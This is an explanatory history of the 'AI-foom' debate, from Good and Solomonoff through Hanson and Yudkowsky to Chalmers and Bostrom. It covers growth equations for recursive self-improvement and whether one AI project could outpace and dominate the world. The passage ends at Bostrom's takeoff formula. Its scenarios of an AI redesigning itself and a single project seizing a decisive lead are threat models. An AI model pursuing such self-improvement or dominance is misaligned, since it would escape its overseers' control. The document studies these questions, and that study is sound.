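# The AI-foom debate since 2008: how the case for a fast AI takeoff has been revisited and refined

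## What an intelligence explosion is, and the argument before 2008

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence improves artificial intelligence, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea dates from the 1950s. Its best-known discussion took place in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, and the subject became known as "foom". The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which also contains the transcript of a live debate between the two in 2011 and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

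Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have reopened the argument many times since 2008, and the question has shifted. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local jump in which one AI improves itself and far surpasses everything else within weeks or hours. Now that AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, people more often ask whether automated AI research would speed up faster than new ideas become harder to find. The main parts of the argument, including some of the mathematics, were in print before Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate.

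### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good and takes up a few sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Suppose somebody builds one. The reasoning then runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
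2. The ultraintelligent machine therefore surpasses every human at designing machines.
3. So it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine would be a better designer still and would design a better one, and so on.
5. The chain of machines leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps follow from the definition. The third assumes that a better machine is possible. The definition also compares the machine with "any man", but industries design computers, and a machine that outdoes the best individual may still fall short of an industry. The argument depends most on the fourth step, the repetition, which Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is only implicit in Good's text.

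A made-up example shows why it matters. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next manages 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. If each machine manages 10 percent instead, the level keeps doubling about every seven rounds. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but both series fit his definition. Which one is realistic depends on whether better designers make enough further progress to keep the process going, and most of the later dispute is about this.

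Good also said little about how anyone would reach the first ultraintelligent machine. A speaker on British television in 1962 had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, it could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost". He gave no argument for the factor of two, which is a guess covering the whole distance from an ordinary mind to one beyond any human.

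Good (1959) made a clearer claim about timing in an earlier version of the argument. He supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size", and inferred that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He recommended that researchers simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take something like 13 to 30 years, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. These errors suggest that he misjudged how hard AI is, but they have little bearing on what would happen once machines could design machines.

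### The growth equation

A short equation makes the missing premise precise:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p sets how strongly today's level feeds back into tomorrow's progress. If A doubles, the speed of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^p. The next doubling also has twice as far to go, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. Suppose the first doubling takes two years:

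| p | Length of successive doublings (years) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7, 8 … | about 150 years |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 … | about 15 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | just under 4 years |

With p below 1, AI does help to improve AI, and the level rises for ever, but every doubling takes longer than the last. Good's chain continues and nothing explodes. At exactly 1 the doublings come at a steady rhythm, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 1 they get shorter and shorter, and their total length is finite: four years when p is 2, about thirty when p is 1.1. On a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word. (Economists later split p into the strength of extra research labour and the rate at which ideas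 get harder to find, whose ratio r is above 1 in the same cases.)

The rows for 1 and 1.1 look similar at first. Four doublings take eight years in the row for 1 and a little over seven in the row for 1.1, a difference that noisy data could easily obscure. But only the curve for 1.1 goes to infinity at a finite date.

A second difficulty is that p depends on how A is measured, so any claim about p needs to specify the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard chess scores, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. The same history therefore gives p = 0 on the first scale and p = 1 on the second.

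### Solomonoff's example and the years before 2008

Ray Solomonoff, an American AI researcher, put numbers on the loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the steady fall in the price of computing and asked what would happen once machines did the research behind it. Ord gives a stripped-down version. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and suppose AI programs do all the work of achieving the next doubling. They now run twice as fast, so they need one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, then three months, and so on:

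2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The running total approaches four years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings finish within four years. This is the p = 2 row of the table.

The model Solomonoff wrote down is slower because it includes a budget. It tracks the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and the computing power that a dollar buys. Money spent on AI enlarges the community, and a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. That cost halves every four years with humans alone, and every two years once there is as much artificial talent as human. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. They take 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as with the full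 budget. Solomonoff estimated that this process would start about forty years in the future, when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars instead of 100 billion.

Solomonoff's argument has the same weak point as Good's. In his equations, a community twice as large always makes costs fall twice as fast, however much progress has already happened, so ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff did see part of the problem. Cheaper computing had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. Ord adds that Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power on chips, has needed ever more researchers and capital, and that factories need time to produce a new generation of chips however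 fast it is designed. Ord builds this delay into an analysis of how long each trip round the loop must take.

Around 2000, the roboticist Hans Moravec refined the model by asking how much faster each generation of machines has to be. Suppose the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on. The generations then take two years, one year, eight months, six months, and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so there is no finite date for a singularity. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number, the first generation takes two years, the second six months and the third under three months, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, though often associated with the singularity, thought a literal one unlikely. By Ord's account, Kurzweil preferred an equation whose solution grows faster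 than any exponential but stays finite at every date, reasoning that infinite knowledge is hard to get from a finite world.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did most to spread the word "singularity" in this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines smarter than humans to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and said he would be surprised if the first smarter-than-human machine arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge too relied largely on the trend in hardware. So the case that Hanson and Yudkowsky inherited in 2008 relied heavily on computers getting faster and cheaper, and included much less about how software improves.

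### Why nobody reads the infinity literally

Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a growth factor of at least 100. He wrote that when equations in science go to infinity, they usually stop being valid before that point. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. The claim is only that a curve of this shape might fit better than an exponential over some important stretch.

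World population is a recent, real example. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates covering two thousand years and got an exponent p of almost exactly 2. They reasoned, somewhat as Good did, that people communicate and cooperate, so more people make for better living conditions and faster growth. The curve matched the estimates to within about 7 percent and reached infinity in late 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

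That date passed a few weeks ago with about eight billion people alive. The 1960 formula gives around 50 billion for 2023. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says population growth diverged from the formula in about 1993, partly because of declining birth rates. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with modern data and found that it fits well from about 1700 to 2000, when population grew roughly tenfold, but not before or after.

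The curve's record gives both camps some support. Its fit was not a coincidence, and in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many professional forecasts. But nobody could tell from the fit when the curve would fail, and families began having fewer children long before the planet ran out of room. An AI explosion could likewise end because of something nobody had included in the model.

### Speed, locality and ceiling

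"Will there be an intelligence explosion?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

Takeoff speed refers to how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman. People have used "fast" for anything from hours to a decade, so the word means little without a timescale.

Locality concerns whether improvements accumulate inside one project, which then gets ahead, or spread through many companies and the wider economy, so that everyone's AI improves together. The growth equation fits either case, because A could stand for one machine or for all the AI software in the world.

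The ceiling is how far the process goes before it levels off. In the bare equation, growth never stops, even with p below 1, so a ceiling must come from an extra term that starts small and grows. Ord lists several candidates for what could impose one. An ideal reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world. Silicon chips may top out far below what physics allows, and neural networks may top out far below the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills. An explosion could stall at any of these points, so it is a further claim that it would reach something like perfect rationality.

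The answers can vary independently. Ten companies might all go from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within six months without any of them gaining a clear lead, which would be fast but not local. One project might pull ahead of the rest over fifteen years, which would be local but slow. A feedback loop could also run very fast inside a single laboratory and level off after a hundredfold gain.

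Speed does affect locality, though. If a project is three months ahead of its nearest rival, its AI is about 9 percent more capable when capability doubles every two years, but eight times as capable when it doubles every month. Whether the leader keeps that advantage depends on how easily rivals can copy, buy or steal what it has found, which none of the growth models above includes.

Before 2008, writers mostly did not separate the three questions of speed, height and locality. Good's 1959 report describes a very short transition that ends with a great many machines rather than one. Solomonoff calculated the speed in years and guessed at a minimum for the height. He treated the world's computer scientists, human and artificial, as a single community, so his model has no rivals. In his first posts in November 2008, Hanson went straight to locality and asked what it would take for one small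 team, improving its own tools, to outrun everybody else.

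## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hanson posed the problem as an investment decision. He imagined a company, UberTool, that had found a set of tools good for improving one another. It wanted millions from a venture capitalist and planned to keep the improved tools to itself until its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He and Yudkowsky argued the question through November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, with guest posts from the economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman.

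Hanson drew on the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking, including better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team made a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Engelbart foresaw how computing would develop more clearly than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have helped. He argued that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users, and he questioned why a small team of AI minds would be any different.

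According to Hanson's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, both men thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

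### Yudkowsky's history of optimisers

Yudkowsky's argument starts with what he called optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you shuffle the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get anything that can travel. The less likely a good design is to arise by chance, the more powerful the process that found it.

On this account, the universe had no search process for billions of years. A star that burned for longer did not make the next star burn for longer. Then molecules began to copy themselves with occasional errors, some of the errors made them better at copying themselves, and natural selection followed. Natural selection is slow, needing millions of years to produce a complex new design. Human brains were far faster once people could pass on skills through language and writing. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent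 parts in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky cared most about what stayed the same during all this. Evolution produced cats through mutation, recombination and reproduction. Cats are far more complicated than that process, but they don't change it. A few innovations did, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution searches. People, likewise, have invented science and writing, which improve how they think, but they still think with the same brain as the first farmers. So history has sped up mainly because each discovery opens the way to others, while the discoverer stays the same. If an AI could redesign itself, the discoverer would change too.

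### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described several ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden jump. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did.

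A cycle is a cascade that repeats. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

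In the comments, a reader called Tyrrell objected that Fermi had a model that let him predict which layer would matter, while Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. Tyrrell thought that if anyone in the debate was claiming to be Fermi, it was Hanson, who at least had a theory that produced numbers. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, because neutrons repeat the same step while a programmer has to find a new improvement each time. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he said that no mathematics would predict the trajectory, because feeding a system's output back into itself magnifies every small irregularity.

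Hanson found recursion the hardest part of Yudkowsky's argument to accept. He asked why computer tools that help to make better computer tools should not count as recursive too. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky replied with the example of a friend who hears about compound interest and buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year, but spends the $500 every year. The friend is richer than before, but nothing compounds. Yudkowsky thought office software was mostly like this, because it made people more productive without making them much better at inventing the next generation of software.

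Yudkowsky worked through a similar case in *Recursion, Magic* (2008). An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites programs to make them run faster. Suppose somebody runs one on its own code and it becomes 20 percent faster, and the extra speed lets it find a few more improvements on the next pass. The total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never exceeds 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k, the ratio between successive gains, is 0.2.

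EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. It used rules of thumb, some of which proposed changes to other rules or to themselves. EURISKO won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its self-improvements led to too few further improvements, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped prune its rules. Yudkowsky concluded that giving a program access to its own workings is not enough if it lacks the intelligence to use that access.

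### Folding the curve

The argument for a sharp change then goes as follows:

1. Evolution pushed on brains with roughly constant force, and human brains of roughly constant design pushed on technology.
2. Even so, the products improved at a steady or rising rate.
3. An AI that works on its own design turns its output into more pushing force.
4. The resulting curve should therefore be much steeper than anything in history, unless the AI is too weak to get started.

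Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed depends on how far the wheelbarrow has already gone, the distance grows exponentially. He thought AI progress would be either nearly flat or explosive, with a narrow range between the two where people could comfortably keep up. He expected most AIs to make nearly flat progress, and wrote in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that a process folded in on itself this way "can bottleneck for a billion years".

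The wheelbarrow example shows a gap in the argument. Exponential growth is only p = 1 in the growth equation, and folding the curve does not guarantee a higher p. Yudkowsky answered the worry about rising difficulty by arguing that evolution had turned apes into humans under roughly constant selection pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is some evidence that better brains did not get much harder to find between ape and human, but it is a single case of a different kind of search, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was still reasoning by analogy.

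### Why one project might keep the gain

Yudkowsky also used Engelbart to explain locality. Suppose a team produces 1 percent of the technical progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside. A tool that makes the team 50 percent more productive then adds only 0.5 percent to its overall rate of progress, so the team cannot get far ahead of the rest of the world. But if its AI does more and more of the research that the team once got from outside, a larger share of each improvement feeds into the next one.

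Small leads then start to matter. Yudkowsky gave the example of several countries racing to copy human minds into computers, where the copies run at 10,000 times human speed. A lead of 50 minutes would give the copies nearly a year of working time, and if they spent it making themselves faster, the lead would grow. The example also assumes machines that can build almost anything from raw atoms. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, but he thought it showed why races become less stable as more of the research happens inside computers.

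Yudkowsky argued that the leading AI project might not trade with everyone else. He wrote a dialogue, set when humans were new, in which a sceptic predicts that humans will trade ideas with chimpanzees. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genes with humans, so they should be 95 percent as good at it. In fact, a chimpanzee can't offer enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have less in common with one another than ordinary technology companies do, because their systems would have different architectures. Even if AIs traded among themselves, they might have no way to apply the improvements to human brains and no reason to share the results with people.

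### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson looked for guidance in the history of economic growth. He saw long periods of steady growth, separated by a few abrupt jumps to a much faster rate: the appearance of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. (He sometimes added the appearance of animal brains, 600 million years ago.) In figures he published in 2008, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth more than 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again.

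If the pattern continued, another change was perhaps due already, and would be well overdue within a century. Hanson expected the change to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. His arithmetic is loose, since a speed-up of 250 would cut a 15-year doubling time to about three weeks, but a speed-up of 60 would cut it to three months.

Hanson's 2008 forecast had the economy doubling every month, which is about four thousandfold growth in a year. He disagreed with Yudkowsky more about who would share in the growth than about its speed. Even so, people often describe Hanson as the one who expected slow change. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), remembers his position as a gradual revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That describes the mechanism well but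 understates the speed Hanson forecast.

Hanson thought the answer to that question depended mainly on how easily information leaks. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because the losers had almost no way to copy what the winners had. Early farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages because their neighbours could watch them, hire their workers and buy their products. He thought information had come to leak more easily over time, partly because people share more standards, and he saw no reason for AI to reverse this.

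Hanson also suspected that futurists underrate how much people depend on one another. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he gave the examples of self-sufficient space colonies and single machines that can manufacture anything. He argued that a small isolated group becomes more capable as technology advances, but a small group that trades does too and stays far ahead. He thought that software made up of many interdependent parts would probably become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for human.

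### Brain emulation and Shulman's objection

Hanson expected the next change to come from emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains. He thought hand-coded AI was progressing slowly, and he noted that most veteran AI researchers believed success was many decades off. He guessed from trends in the relevant technologies that emulation would take two to six decades.

Hanson described how a race to emulate the human brain might go. Dozens of groups try once an attempt becomes cheap enough. One produces a copy that is clearly sane and cooperative, and its rivals invest heavily. The leader is probably no more than a year ahead, since there are not many different ways to emulate a brain. It easily cuts the cost of its emulations by several orders of magnitude, but further savings are hard to find. It starts selling them because the revenue is irresistible. The leading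 country might come to dominate the world about as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but no more.

Shulman thought this overlooked what emulations would be used for. A project with the first affordable emulation of a skilled engineer can run huge numbers of copies and set them to improving emulation itself. He offered a small model, which in modern notation is

ds/dt = h·e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h is the amount of computing hardware, and e is how many emulated researchers one unit of hardware can run. Hardware stays fixed in the short run, but research raises e, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who then do more research. This is an early version of the software-only intelligence explosion that researchers modelled in detail in 2025.

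Whether the doublings get shorter or longer depends on whether e rises more or less than in proportion to s, as with p in the growth equation. Shulman emphasised hardware, arguing that a tenfold increase would set off an immediate explosion. In the equation, however, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast. That could matter enormously in a race, but it cannot make slowing growth accelerate.

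Hanson objected that Shulman had made an economic mistake. He argued that a company using an emulation for its own research gives up the rent it could have charged for it, so making emulations gives the company no special advantage in making them cheaper. Miller added that a promising rival could raise money on the capital markets. Shulman replied that only the leading company would know how to make affordable emulations, that selling them could give the secret away, and that a government would probably seize the technology anyway. Hanson's reasoning works well if rivals can rent the leader's emulated researchers on equal terms, but much less well if the leader keeps them all for its own use.

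### The quarrel over method

Yudkowsky sorted predictions into three kinds. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket from its parts. Predictions about a familiar kind of project, such as one that people tend to be too optimistic about, should instead rely on how similar projects turned out. Neither method works for something truly new, where the best anyone can do is think about the causes and draw loose conclusions when the evidence is very one-sided. He put AI in this third group. He argued that since human engineers produced Moore's law, replacing them with better minds running a million times faster should speed up progress, whatever the old trend was, though he declined to say by how much.

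Hanson answered that all thinking about new things relies on abstractions from old things. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you look at its length and weight, and to decide whether it would look good on a wall, you look at its texture and colour. Neither set of features is deeper; they suit different purposes. He argued that economists had tested their abstractions about growth on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely made up his own.

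Hanson then tried to test them. He reasoned that if changes to the optimiser itself matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with such changes, and human culture should have produced a much larger acceleration than farming or industry. But the last three transitions looked about equally large to him. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little for crops.

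Yudkowsky said he had never meant his theory to yield that kind of prediction. He was interested in how fast new designs appear, while growth figures measure the number of copies. In his example, a wolf that is 20 percent better at hunting but needs 10 percent more food could replace the older wolves and leave fewer wolves overall. Hanson asked what data he had instead.

That was a fair question, and Yudkowsky did not have a good answer. He admitted that his theory had many adjustable parts. Hanson's evidence was thin too, with only three or four events. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke down, Hanson put the probability of a breakdown between a quarter and a half.

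### Content, architecture and the 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Lenat's program EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, which the right design for a mind could supply. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge, and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky said Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, but Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible. If intelligence is mostly content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and specialised methods, then no single discovery gives anyone a decisive lead, and an AI has to acquire its content bit by bit, as people do.

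Yudkowsky's best evidence for the importance of architecture was again the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A few million years of changes to a brain that was already mostly in place produced a species that could reach the moon. This fits his view well, but it also fits Hanson's. Unlike chimpanzees, humans can accumulate culture, and most of what a modern human can do, including reaching the moon, comes from that accumulated content.

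In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson reported that the audience had favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He gave the shift little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

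The live debate narrowed the dispute. Its motion roughly measured locality by the share of the world that the first movers control, and used two historical cases for comparison. In his write-up, Hanson then said the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights are into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. If a few big insights remain, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does, but if there are only many small ones, the rest of the world will find most of them first.

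### What they disagreed about

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a mind capable? | Mostly a large stock of content | A few insights into architecture | Whether simple, general designs beat systems that people fill with knowledge |
| Where does a project's progress come from? | Mostly from the rest of the world | Increasingly from its own AI | The share of research that a company's own AI does |
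| How long does a lead last? | Rivals copy it, typically within a year or so | Days or even minutes could be enough to win | The gap between the leader and its rivals, and whether it grows |
| Can rival projects share parts? | Yes, and those that share do better | Not easily, because their designs differ too much | Whether companies reuse one another's methods and components |
| How sudden is the change? | A few years, then an economy that doubles every week to month | Weeks or hours for a single system | Whether AI leaps ahead before the economy speeds up |
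| Which route comes first? | Brain emulation | Hand-coded AI | Which one reaches human level |

The same result can favour Yudkowsky on one question and Hanson on another. If intelligence comes from a simple, general design, that would count against Hanson on content. But a simple design may also be short enough to explain in a published paper, which would favour Hanson because every rival could then copy it.

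## The case restated as returns on improving intelligence, 2010–2017

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued from analogies and Hanson from the history of growth. Neither had written down how much a smarter designer gains when it designs its successor. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the relationship between a designer's intelligence and its successor's as a premise that people could accept or reject by itself.

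### Chalmers's premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, though he thought years would be a reasonable guess for the last.

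The second step needs what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible. Brain emulation, the route Hanson expected, may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought emulations could still help by researching other methods at high speed.

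The last step is Good's chain of machines, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also gave a version that does without a general notion of intelligence. Let G be any measurable ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. If a is better than b, the thesis requires

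G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Suppose humans can build a programmer 10 percent better than themselves. That machine can then build one at least 10 percent better than the best that humans could build, or at least 1.21 times the human level. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times better than humans. Other abilities rise only if they correlate with G, which here is programming ability, so programming could explode while wisdom stayed the same.

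The inequality leaves out time. If every generation takes equally long, a 10 percent gain per generation is ordinary exponential growth, with p = 1 in the growth equation. Chalmers got faster growth by adding Solomonoff's argument, in which each machine is also twice as fast as the last. But then the acceleration comes from the rising speed, and the proportionality thesis only keeps the gains from dwindling to nothing.

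Chalmers had thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. He pointed out that Alan Turing could design computers while an average person designs nothing important, though the difference in intelligence between them is modest. That compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis has to hold as the problem changes and the easy improvements run out. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still found the case for an explosion plausible, and thought a lack of will or deliberate prevention would be most likely to stop one. When he answered 26 commentaries in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

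### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the same relationship as a return on investment. He asked how much extra thinking an AI gets back from using its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed. He again used k, the multiplication factor of Fermi's reactor, for the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces.

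When k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, the return might be only the logarithm of the effort if the space of possible designs is vast and the good ones are rare. Then 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those to the next round's work raises the yield to just 6.915. When k is slightly above 1, AI grows steadily along with the rest of the economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson, and when k is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

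The reactor also shows why the length of each round matters. About 0.6 percent of its neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and k exceeded 1 only because of them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

Waiting for a new chip factory would slow an AI's self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more computers can start the next round of improvement almost at once. A gain of 0.1 percent every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, so an AI would prefer it to a hundredfold gain that arrives only at the end of the year. For this reason Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He wrote that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence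 might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

### Brains, chess and chips

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was still human evolution, but he now added an argument about energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that better mental algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

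Five million years of better algorithms needed a fourfold increase in hominid brain size rather than a hundredfold one, which counts against any theory in which each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. This doesn't determine k, because returns can be large enough to favor a bigger brain and still be shrinking. Yudkowsky admitted that we can infer very little about the shape of the curve from the brain data. He added that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over the period, so steady progress could hide rising difficulty. He also noted that observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so our own record may make evolving intelligence look easier than it is.

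Hanson attributed the human lead to people's ability to accumulate culture, which may be a one-time gain. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely crossed that threshold, since they pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, while AIs could copy a complete skill from one mind to another. He found it hard to believe that every big threshold had already been crossed. That is a fair reason to doubt that the gain happens only once, but it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from crossing the next threshold.

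Chess provided data on the returns to better hardware and software. When an unchanged program gets exponentially more computing power, it searches linearly deeper and its Elo rating rises roughly linearly. Better software raised ratings much more. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about 500 points more with a fifth of the computing power. (Katja Grace, a researcher who later led AI Impacts, compiled figures on several other kinds of algorithm the same year.) The chess comparison shows that software had a lot of room to improve, but it doesn't test the feedback loop, because people wrote both programs. Yudkowsky himself says chess software improved especially fast after programmers began publishing their source code, which fits Hanson's view of innovation better than his own.

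Yudkowsky noted that Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, but the power of its chips had grown faster. This fact deserves more attention than he gave it. In an invented example, if chips double in power every two years and research effort has to double every four years to keep this up, each doubling of the chips requires 1.41 times as much research as the one before. If the researchers ran on the chips, they would do twice as much research in the same time after each doubling, so the next doubling would take 0.71 times as long and growth would accelerate. If research effort instead had to double every year, each doubling of the chips would require four times as much research as the one before, and would take twice as long even with researchers running on chips.

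So the direction of the process depends on which of the two rates is higher, and both can in principle be measured. But Intel's budget is a poor measure of the effort, because much of it goes to factories, which faster thinking does not build, and because, as Shulman pointed out, Intel can use discoveries made elsewhere.

### What would count as evidence

The quarrel over method also became more precise. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas observed that a steady trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky thought trends in technology could break in the same way once AI did the research. He also objected that everyone who relied on historical comparison seemed to choose a different history, with Kurzweil using Moore's law and Hanson using the rise of farming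 and industry.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its theory as curves of returns on particular investments and say which curves the past had already ruled out. For instance, a theory that counts only the number of minds fails because it implies that ten chimpanzees could replace a human. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models of emulations made this error, since they add workers without making them cleverer. Hanson replied that one can leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

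This was a good standard, but Yudkowsky did not meet it. He conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions, and the paper ends by posing the curves as an open problem.

### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a far larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Its chapter on speed rests on one line, which Katja Grace set out for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

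rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

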